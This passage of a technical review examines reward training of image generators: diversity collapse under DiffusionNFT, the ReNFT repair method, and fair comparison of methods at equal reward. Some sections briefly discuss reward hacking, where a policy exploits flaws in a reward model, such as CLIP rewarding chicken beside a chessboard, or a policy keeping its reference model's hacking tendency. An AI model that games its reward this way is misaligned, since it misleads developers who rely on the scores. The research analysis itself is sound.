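| None (original FLUX) | 5.14 | 2.61 |
| DINO | 6.72 | 5.18 |
| PickScore | 6.41 | 6.73 |

Each encoder gave the better result on its own kind of feature. But training with DINO nearly doubled the score on CLIP features, and training with PickScore achieved about four fifths of DINO's gain on DINO features.

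## ReNFT: restoring diversity after collapse

Bao and colleagues designed ReNFT (Repair NFT) for policies that have already collapsed, on which a diversity bonus has little effect. The method takes an image generator that scores well but has lost most of its variety, and trains it for another 50 steps on pairs of images that the generator would not normally produce. The original reward still determines which image in each pair is better.

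### A policy collapsed by DiffusionNFT

To get collapsed policies, Bao and colleagues used the algorithm that Zheng, Chen and colleagues proposed in *DiffusionNFT* (2025). It learns from finished pictures, so it doesn't need the probability of each denoising step. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of pictures, and the method converts their rewards into weights r from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for an average picture. It then adds noise to each picture, and the network predicts the velocity v, which is the noise minus the picture. In the version Bao and colleagues use, the loss is

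r × ‖v_θ − v‖² + (1 − r) × ‖(2v_old − v_θ) − v‖²,

where v_θ is the policy's prediction and v_old comes from a copy of the policy that lags behind it. The first term pulls the policy towards pictures with high rewards. The second replaces the prediction with its mirror image on the other side of v_old, so fitting a bad picture pushes the policy away from it. For example, if v_old is 1.0 and the bad picture's velocity is 1.4, the second term is smallest when the policy predicts 0.6.

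Zheng and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to raise the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. Bao and colleagues trained the same generator separately on PickScore and on GenEval. They updated only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the generator's frozen original weights.

### The suppression hypothesis

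This kind of training shows the generator no new pictures. It learns only from its own samples, so Bao and colleagues argue that it can make some kinds of picture more common and others rarer, but that all of them come from pretraining. They conclude that collapse is "suppression, not deletion", and describe each update roughly as

new probability of a kind ∝ old probability × exp(η × the kind's average reward),

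where η sets the size of the update. Suppose two kinds start out equally likely and each update multiplies the odds between them by 1.1. After 50 updates the odds are 117 to 1, and after 100 they are nearly 14,000 to 1. The rarer kind has practically vanished from the samples, but its probability is still above zero, so further training could raise it again.

The equation assumes the conclusion, though, because multiplying a probability by a positive number can never bring it to zero. Real training changes weights that all kinds of picture share, so it could damage the network's ability to draw a kind that no longer appears among the training samples. Bao and colleagues call the equation an interpretation, not the exact update rule.

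### What the policy adds unasked

At each repair step, the current policy generates 24 pictures from an empty prompt. The reward never applies to such pictures, so any change in them is a side effect of training on other prompts. Before training, the pictures had unrelated subjects, scenes and styles. After training on PickScore, they were mostly warm-toned, highly detailed portraits of women. After training on GenEval, they were mostly single full-length figures against plain backgrounds.

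These samples reveal a tendency without extra labels or reward models, but they don't identify its cause. The training prompts may contribute along with the reward, and Bao and colleagues note that the PickScore prompts lean towards the same preferences. A bias that depends on the prompt might not appear in the samples at all. Like D²-Align, ReNFT therefore assumes that much of the bias is the same for every prompt.

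ReNFT next selects prompts far from this tendency. It uses SigLIP2, a network similar to CLIP, to embed the 24 pictures and 1,000 candidate prompts, then picks the prompts with the lowest average similarity to the pictures. If the policy tends towards portraits of women, a prompt for an empty harbour would probably rank well. When Bao and colleagues chose prompts at random instead, the reward changed in almost the same way, but diversity rose only briefly and then fell below its starting level.

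This ablation shows that the choice of prompts matters, but not that the empty-prompt samples are the best basis for choosing them, because prompts far from the policy's most common subject may just cover more varied subjects. Choosing prompts by their distance from the original generator's empty-prompt samples would test this.

### Two routes from the same noise

For each chosen prompt, ReNFT generates two pictures from the same initial noise, in 36 denoising steps each. For the first picture, the frozen base model takes one step, the policy takes two, and the pattern repeats. For the second, the policy takes two steps with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The base model's steps can lead to a layout that the policy now rarely produces. The empty-prompt steps strengthen the policy's tendency to produce things the prompt didn't ask for.

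The original reward then ranks the two pictures, and DiffusionNFT's mirrored loss pulls the policy towards the winner and away from the loser. With PickScore, ReNFT requires at least half of the winners to come from the base-model route. If that route wins only four pairs out of ten, ReNFT reverses the result of the pair that the route lost by the smallest margin, so the policy learns to favour a picture that the reward model ranked lower. GenEval often gives both pictures the same score, so ReNFT doesn't use this requirement and instead splits the ties about evenly, slightly favouring the base-model route.

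Each update applies the loss at seven noise levels. At the highest level, ReNFT reuses the noise from which both pictures began, so the network has the same input for the winner and the loser. Setting the derivative of the squared loss to zero then gives

predicted picture = old predicted picture + (winner − loser) / 2.

Whatever the two pictures have in common cancels out. On each route, the policy takes two thirds of the steps with the full prompt, so the shared features probably include much of what earns the reward, which may help explain why most of the reward remains. Fresh noise at this level kept the reward higher but restored much less diversity.

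After the repair, the policy generates pictures in the ordinary way, without base-model or empty-prompt steps.

### How much variety returned

Bao and colleagues started the repair after 700 steps of DiffusionNFT training on PickScore and after 250 steps on GenEval. They ran it for 50 steps and compared the results with 50 more steps of ordinary training. In the table, DreamSim diversity is the average distance between 12 images generated from the same prompt. The ImageReward and HPS-v2.1 columns show held-out rewards for the policies trained on PickScore.

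| Policy | PickScore | ImageReward | HPS-v2.1 | DreamSim, PickScore training | GenEval | DreamSim, GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.73 | 1.06 | 0.295 | 0.242 | 0.654 | 0.339 |
| Flow-GRPO | 22.90 | 1.31 | 0.305 | 0.122 | 0.802 | 0.176 |
| DiverseGRPO | 22.99 | 1.27 | 0.332 | 0.163 | 0.869 | 0.198 |
| E²PO, reproduced | 23.17 | 1.34 | 0.327 | 0.166 | 0.921 | 0.204 |
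| DiffusionNFT | 23.51 | 1.44 | 0.327 | 0.119 | 0.946 | 0.149 |
| ReNFT | 23.26 | 1.41 | 0.323 | 0.189 | 0.937 | 0.231 |

ReNFT produced the most varied outputs of any trained policy, and only DiffusionNFT scored higher on the training rewards. E²PO adds variety by altering prompt embeddings. Its row in the table may understate its performance, because the E²PO paper reports higher rewards of 23.38 and 0.932.

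ReNFT regained 57% of the lost DreamSim diversity under PickScore and 43% under GenEval. On two other diversity measures, it regained between 50% and 80%.

ReNFT kept 86% of DiffusionNFT's improvement over the untrained generator on PickScore and 97% on GenEval. Bao and colleagues say that ReNFT kept 98.9% of DiffusionNFT's PickScore, but this understates the loss because the untrained generator already has 92% of that score.

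All these percentages depend on the settings used for the untrained generator. Bao and colleagues ran it with classifier-free guidance, which usually raises quality and makes the pictures less varied, but ran the DiffusionNFT and ReNFT policies without guidance. Zheng and colleagues found that guidance alone raised the untrained generator's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.63. DiffusionNFT starts from the unguided generator, which may have been more varied than the first row suggests.

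Bao and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the PickScore experiment with nearly the same settings on two newer generators, the FLUX.2-klein-base models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. ReNFT regained 35% of the lost DreamSim diversity and kept 88% of the PickScore improvement on the smaller model, compared with 44% and 76% on the larger one. All the runs used the same random seed, so these experiments don't measure how much the size of the effect might vary between seeds.

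### Whether quality survived

Measured diversity can rise because the pictures have become defective. When Bao and colleagues shortened the repeating pattern to two steps, so that half the steps came from the base model or the empty prompt, the pictures developed abnormal colours and contrast. The reward collapsed while measured diversity rose.

The standard version does not break down in this way. With PickScore as the reward, ImageReward and HPS-v2.1 scores fell only slightly from DiffusionNFT's levels. An aesthetic score fell further, from 6.59 to 6.34, but stayed above the 6.03 measured before training. On both FLUX.2 models, ImageReward was slightly higher after the repair than with continued DiffusionNFT training.

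But these scores are weak evidence of what people would prefer. All three rose while DiffusionNFT halved the generator's diversity, so they don't detect collapse, and they may share some of PickScore's biases. The aesthetic score may have dropped because quality fell or because the images lost a finish that the score overrates. Bao and colleagues report no human ratings that would settle this.

The GenEval run gives somewhat clearer evidence because a detector checks the objects in each picture. DiffusionNFT had learned to put objects on plain white backgrounds when the prompt specified a number, presumably because this made them easier to count. In the samples Bao and colleagues show, ReNFT restored varied backgrounds and kept the counts, colours and positions correct.

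### The later decline under PickScore

Under PickScore, diversity peaked about 35 steps into the repair and then declined slightly. At the start, the base-model route won 84% of comparisons against the other route. Its win rate dropped below half around step 20 and was mostly between 32% and 42% from step 50 to step 100.

PickScore increasingly preferred pictures that showed the policy's unrequested tendency. In the later steps, the guard had to reverse at least a tenth of the results to keep the base-model route in the majority. Bao and colleagues therefore stop after 50 steps. ReNFT does not correct the reward's bias, so the repaired policy would probably collapse again if a developer resumed ordinary training.

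The losing pictures came partly from empty-prompt steps, which weaken the influence of the prompt, so the high win rate at the start also doesn't show that the suppressed alternatives get higher PickScores than the policy's usual pictures. Scoring pictures from the base-model route against ordinary pictures from the policy would test this.

Diversity under GenEval did not peak within the 50 steps, and the reward fell less than under PickScore. GenEval's rule-based score leaves more room for variety because a correct picture can have any background.

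### What the base model contributes

The frozen base model takes a third of the steps on one route, so each pair can contain a layout that the collapsed policy would never have chosen. A policy that had lost the ability to produce such layouts could have relearned them from these pictures. Diversity would rise whether the collapse had suppressed that ability or deleted it, so the success of the repair doesn't show which happened.

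Bao and colleagues also point out that pictures generated from the same noise share some of their layout and colours across the original, collapsed and repaired models. If the original generator drew a blue background from certain noise, the collapsed and repaired policies tended to do so too. This suggests that the collapsed policy kept some of the original response to noise. The repaired policy matches the original more closely, but this is less informative because the base model takes the first step on one route, which teaches the policy to respond to noise as the original generator did.

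Developers who trained a LoRA adapter can also recover variety without repairing the model. Removing the adapter restores the original generator completely, and scaling it down restores part of the original behaviour. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) compared scaling down the adapter with shifting gradually from the base model to the trained policy over the denoising steps. The gradual shift gave the better balance of reward and diversity on two older Stable Diffusion models.

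A developer can also blend the two models' predictions at every step:

v = (1 − w) × v_base + w × v_policy.

*Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (Jin, Qiu et al., 2025) shows that if a policy trained with KL coefficient β has reached its target distribution, multiplying the base distribution raised to the power 1 − w by the policy's distribution raised to the power w gives the target for a KL coefficient of β/w. Setting w to 0.5 therefore has roughly the same effect as training with twice the KL penalty.

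Bao and colleagues don't compare ReNFT with any of these methods. The closest evidence comes from *RefMix* (Kim, Simon and colleagues, 2026), which lets the base model take about the first tenth of the steps in generating a picture. Doing this only at sampling time made a DiffusionNFT policy more varied but lowered its reward. Also including such pictures in the training data from the start raised diversity by up to 44% over the DiffusionNFT baseline at the same reward. Training on pictures partly made by the base model therefore seems to increase diversity without the loss of reward that came from changing only the sampling. ReNFT may have the same advantage, and its repaired policy generates pictures without the base model.

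### Separating suppression from deletion

If training suppresses some kinds of image without erasing them, the collapsed model should be able to produce them without the base model. This would matter to anyone who has a collapsed generator but not the original weights.

Some evidence for suppression comes from distillation, which trains a fast generator to match a slower one while using only a few generation steps, and often reduces variety. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that distilled generators keep the original's internal representations of concepts. In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026), Tang, Wang and colleagues then tested how small a change would restore the variety.

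ReNFT first replaced the opening step of a distilled four-step generator with the original model's steps over the same interval. Diversity rose from 0.214 to 0.312, compared with 0.269 for the original model, so the remaining three steps could evidently still turn different starting points into different pictures. ReNFT then froze the distilled generator and added 72,192 trainable parameters, about 0.004% of the generator's total, that act only in the first step. Diversity reached 0.294.

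The added numbers are the same for every prompt and noise sample, so they can hardly store the missing pictures. Most of the recovered variety must already have been available in the frozen generator. Running the same test on a policy collapsed by reward training would be much more informative than ReNFT, because ReNFT retrains the whole adapter.

An even stricter test would use no base model. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) freeze a distilled generator and adjust only the initial noise until four pictures for a prompt differ from one another. With SDXL-Turbo, this raised DreamSim diversity from 0.262 to 0.457 and slightly raised the quality score. If such a search on Bao and colleagues' collapsed policy found good pictures of the missing kinds, that would show its weights can still produce them.

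Failing to find a mode in a collapsed model would not prove that training had deleted it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) studied diffusion models that developers had edited to forget a concept. Some appeared to have lost the concept in one kind of test but produced it in another, so the researchers recommend using several independent tests.

The cleanest test of whether an ability survives reward training would include a generator that never had it. One could train two small generators on the same pictures, but leave side views of elephants out of the second's set. Reward training would then make the first stop producing side views. Both would get the same repair, with no base model and no side views among the training pictures. If side views returned only in the first generator, its weights had retained the ability to produce them. If they returned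 in neither, one could add side views to the repair a few at a time and count how many each generator needed. If the first needed clearly fewer, reward training had left part of the ability intact.

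## Comparing methods at equal reward

ReNFT made a collapsed generator more varied than further DiffusionNFT training did, but also left it with a lower PickScore. An earlier DiffusionNFT checkpoint with the same PickScore as the ReNFT model might have been just as varied. A similar doubt applies to many earlier comparisons, including the comparison of D²-Align at 20 steps with GRPO at 300. Training for reward usually reduces variety, so anything that weakens the training can make a method look good at preserving variety.

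### The reward–diversity frontier

One way to compare methods is to plot each policy as a point, with reward on one axis and diversity on the other. The checkpoints of a training run typically form a curve from low reward and high diversity to high reward and low diversity. Stopping early selects an earlier point on this curve. Raising β also trades reward for diversity, because it keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The reward–diversity frontier is the set of best available trade-offs, where gaining on one measure means losing on the other. A new method is an improvement if it reaches better trade-offs than the old one could reach by stopping early or changing β.

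The figures in this table are invented.

| Policy (invented) | Reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Baseline, 100 steps | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Baseline, 200 steps | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Baseline, 300 steps | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Baseline with a higher β, 300 steps | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| New method, 300 steps | 0.33 | 0.50 |

After 300 steps, the new method's diversity is 39% higher than the baseline's, at about 0.50, and its reward is 0.33. The baseline passed the same reward around step 150, when its diversity was also about 0.50. At equal reward, the new method therefore doesn't improve diversity, and raising β would have worked slightly better.

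A fair test should include both early stopping and a range of KL penalty weights (β), because the two methods can give different results. Liu and colleagues found in their Flow-GRPO experiments that a suitable KL penalty was not equivalent to early stopping. The penalised policy trained for longer, but it reached the same reward as the unpenalised policy and preserved image quality.

Varying β does not necessarily trace the frontier, even if training reaches its target exactly. For the cat names, MARA's target at β = 0.1 has an average reward of 0.992 and an effective number of names of 2.5. The standard target reaches the same average reward at β ≈ 0.065, where its effective number of names is 1.9.

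*Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) defines the frontier differently, requiring every output to score above a floor. It proves that the original model, restricted to outputs above the floor, is as diverse as any other policy that meets the floor and has a finite KL divergence from the original. Varying β, which sets the strength of an exponential reward weighting, traces a different curve. Diversity in the proof must mean the range of possible outputs rather than how evenly the policy uses them, because with a floor of 1.0 the restricted model would still name Smokey six times as often as Pewter, and equal shares would give a higher effective number.

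Sweeping β also requires a penalty that works as intended. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that the same β can have different effects in different programs. The simplest estimate of the KL divergence is log π(y) − log π₀(y) for a sampled output. Subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Putting it directly in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, because

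sum of π(y) × ∇ log π(y) = sum of ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

With some implementations of the KL penalty, raising its coefficient β adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference model. Training Qwen2.5-7B with such an implementation became unstable at β = 0.1 and β = 1. A baseline with "a KL penalty of 0.1" may therefore have had no effective penalty.

### Image generators at matched scores

In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) set out to compare methods by their diversity at a fixed reward of 0.38 and their reward at a fixed diversity of 1.285. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image generator, to raise its CLIP score on prompts such as "a dog washing dishes". Their method, iADD, first updates only five of the 20 denoising steps, then gradually adds the others. During training, it also splits each generation into four branches and drops the less promising ones.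 All three trained policies in the table have a KL penalty.

| Policy | CLIP score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3565 | 1.3067 |
| DPOK | 0.3582 | 1.2855 |
| B²-DiffuRL | 0.3646 | 1.2784 |
| iADD | 0.3800 | 1.3002 |

The figures don't quite fit the description, because if iADD's diversity is 1.3002 at a reward of 0.38, its reward should be higher than 0.38 once its diversity has fallen to 1.285. Each row probably describes a single checkpoint. The comparison is still informative, because iADD beats the other two trained policies on both diversity and reward. Stopping those two earlier might have raised their diversity but would have lowered their rewards further. Neupane and colleagues say that iADD did better without the KL penalty, but the table has no row for that version.

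The diversity measure is less convincing. It is a version of the Inception Score, which rises when images differ from one another but also when each image is easier to classify. Neupane and colleagues computed it with CLIP, so both axes depend on the same kind of network. They also used LPIPS, a separate measure of visual distance, to compare images made from the same prompt. A version of iADD built on GRPO had slightly higher LPIPS diversity than DanceGRPO (0.778 compared with 0.762) and also a higher reward (a CLIP score of 0.413 compared with 0.389).

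Methods that reach the same reward can require different amounts of compute. To reach a CLIP score of 0.388, iADD needed 7.43 GPU-hours, while DDPO, the algorithm it extends, needed 2.55.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* also reports that its method, DRIFT, produced 4% to 81% more diversity than competing methods at matched reward, and 14% to 56% more reward at matched diversity. The baselines include GRPO with a KL penalty, so weaker optimisation is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The wide ranges show that the gain depends heavily on the comparison.

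In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) compare methods across the whole reward-diversity frontier instead of at one matched score. They show that many ways of training image generators on a reward share the same underlying objective, and they redesign several of them to learn faster. On HPS-v2.1, they plotted reward against DreamSim diversity for three of the redesigned methods and found them no worse than their baselines. The redesigns therefore seem to reach a given reward sooner without losing more diversity, but they do not clearly improve the trade-off between the two.

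Their results also show why distance from the reference model is a poor measure of diversity. One baseline, VGG-Flow, includes a small correction network that slightly improved its trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model. When Lee and colleagues measured DreamSim diversity instead of distance, VGG-Flow did about as well or slightly better without the network.

Measuring small differences between methods at equal reward also requires several training runs. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), language models trained with a KL penalty and stopped early had win rates of 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% with three random seeds. The paper's method, which penalises large gradients, beat the KL penalty by only 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points on the same seeds. Comparing single runs with different seeds could therefore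 have favoured either method.

### A KL penalty that works in one domain and fails in another

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The rewards are verifiable, not learned: a program checks whether each answer is correct and which kind of solution it uses. In PantryPlan, the model chooses ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional targets. In MathIR, it solves algebra problems, and different sequences of steps count as different solutions.

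The table compares the penalty with a replay method that stores one correct example of each kind of solution found in training and keeps training on them equally. Accuracy is the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct. Diversity is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different kinds of solution.

| Domain | Method | Diversity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
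| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

The KL penalty performs best on both measures in PantryPlan. In MathIR, it yields slightly more diversity but far fewer correct answers. This is probably because a strong penalty preserves the reference model's behavior. In PantryPlan, the untrained model's diversity was already about 0.91, so staying close to it was enough. Testing the penalty at only one β or in only one domain would be misleading.

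Two other studies of language models also found that a strong penalty can hurt performance, though neither result includes a diversity measure. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), β = 0.04 delayed a collapse in training on mathematics but left accuracy well below that of the paper's own method. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had reduced the share of reward-hacking answers by 0.10. Raising β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 and cancelled this reduction, because the penalty preserved the reference model's tendency to hack the reward.

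d'Aliberti and colleagues use diversity among correct answers because a simple count of different correct answers also rises with accuracy. Suppose one policy is right 20% of the time and divides its correct answers evenly among four solutions. Another is right 90% of the time, but gives one solution in 75% of its answers and each of three others in 5%. In eight attempts, the first finds 1.3 different solutions on average and the second finds 2.0, although the second is much more concentrated. With a count like this, a method that optimises harder can look more diverse.

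### When the trained reward is biased

These comparisons are valid only if policies with the same reward are equally good, which is doubtful if the reward is biased. Suppose ordinary training raises the score by 0.05, of which 0.02 comes from better pictures and 0.03 from a glossy finish that the reward model overrates. A corrected method raises the score by 0.02, all of it from better pictures. If the two parts of the ordinary gain grow in proportion, then at an early checkpoint where the score has risen by 0.02, only 0.008 of that comes from better pictures. The two policies would count as equally good when matched on the trained reward, although picture quality has improved two and a half times as much under the corrected method.

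A method can therefore look worse on the frontier because it does not exploit the reward model. A method that exploits a flaw in the model can look better if its outputs stay varied. Neupane and colleagues found that CLIP may give a picture of cooked chicken beside a chessboard a high score for "chicken playing chess". A policy that produced many different pictures of this kind would score well on both reward and diversity.

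*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives direct evidence that equal trained reward need not mean equal quality. It compares a run with β = 0.06 and a fixed reference model to a run with β = 0.3 in which the current policy periodically replaced the reference model. The settings were chosen so that the trained rewards should match after five replacements, and they were similar at that point. But a separate "gold" reward, used as a stand-in for true quality, was significantly higher for the run with replacements.

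One alternative is to plot a held-out reward instead of the trained one. In He and colleagues' GenEval experiment, GRPO without a KL penalty reached a high trained reward but had poor diversity and did poorly on held-out scores such as HPSv3, so it had not given up diversity in return for better pictures. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) similarly found that adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to training on GenEval improved most of the other rewards it measured.

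However, held-out rewards can disagree. When Lee and colleagues trained an image generator with GenEval as the reward, its CLIP score rose from 0.289 to 0.316 but its PickScore fell from 22.67 to 22.28. They suggest that GenEval gives higher scores to simple, unambiguous pictures, while PickScore also takes aesthetics into account. Whether the policy appears to have improved therefore depends on the score used. Held-out rewards also can't reveal a bias they share with the training reward.

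Human ratings don't rely on another reward model, but rating enough checkpoints to draw a curve is expensive. Neupane and colleagues asked 40 people to choose the best of four pictures, one from each method, for 30 prompts. People chose iADD's pictures more often than those from DDPO or B²-DiffuRL. The study covered one checkpoint per method, and choosing between single pictures doesn't measure variety, which needs a separate test. Raters can also have biases, such as a preference for familiar text or attractive faces.

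### Planting a known bias

The third option is to build a task in which true quality is known and deliberately add a bias to the reward. Researchers already test reward models this way. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) added an irrelevant phrase to the start of answers in the preference data and measured the drop in accuracy. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 on data like its training set and by 5.8 on other data, while the paper's corrected model lost much less. Ng and colleagues used synthetic data with known spurious factors.

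These tests show whether a reward model ignores the planted feature, but they don't measure how varied the outputs are from a policy trained against that model. A limited search found no study that plants a known bias in the reward and also measures the diversity of the trained policy's outputs.

PantryPlan would suit this comparison. A researcher could add a small bonus for any valid snack that contains almonds, then train policies on the original reward, the biased reward and a corrected version of the biased reward, using several values of β for each and saving regular checkpoints. The researcher could then use the checker to measure true accuracy and diversity among correct answers, and plot one against the other. At equal accuracy, the difference in diversity between policies trained on the original and biased rewards would show how much the bias had reduced diversity. The position of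 the corrected reward's policies between them would show how much of that loss the correction had prevented.

In such a test, the researcher could also plant two biases and correct only one, which would allow the measurements that Lamparth and colleagues show are enough to detect one bias replacing another. A bonus for almonds is much simpler than a reward model's bias toward glossy pictures, though, so a correction that removes the almond bonus might still fail on the other.
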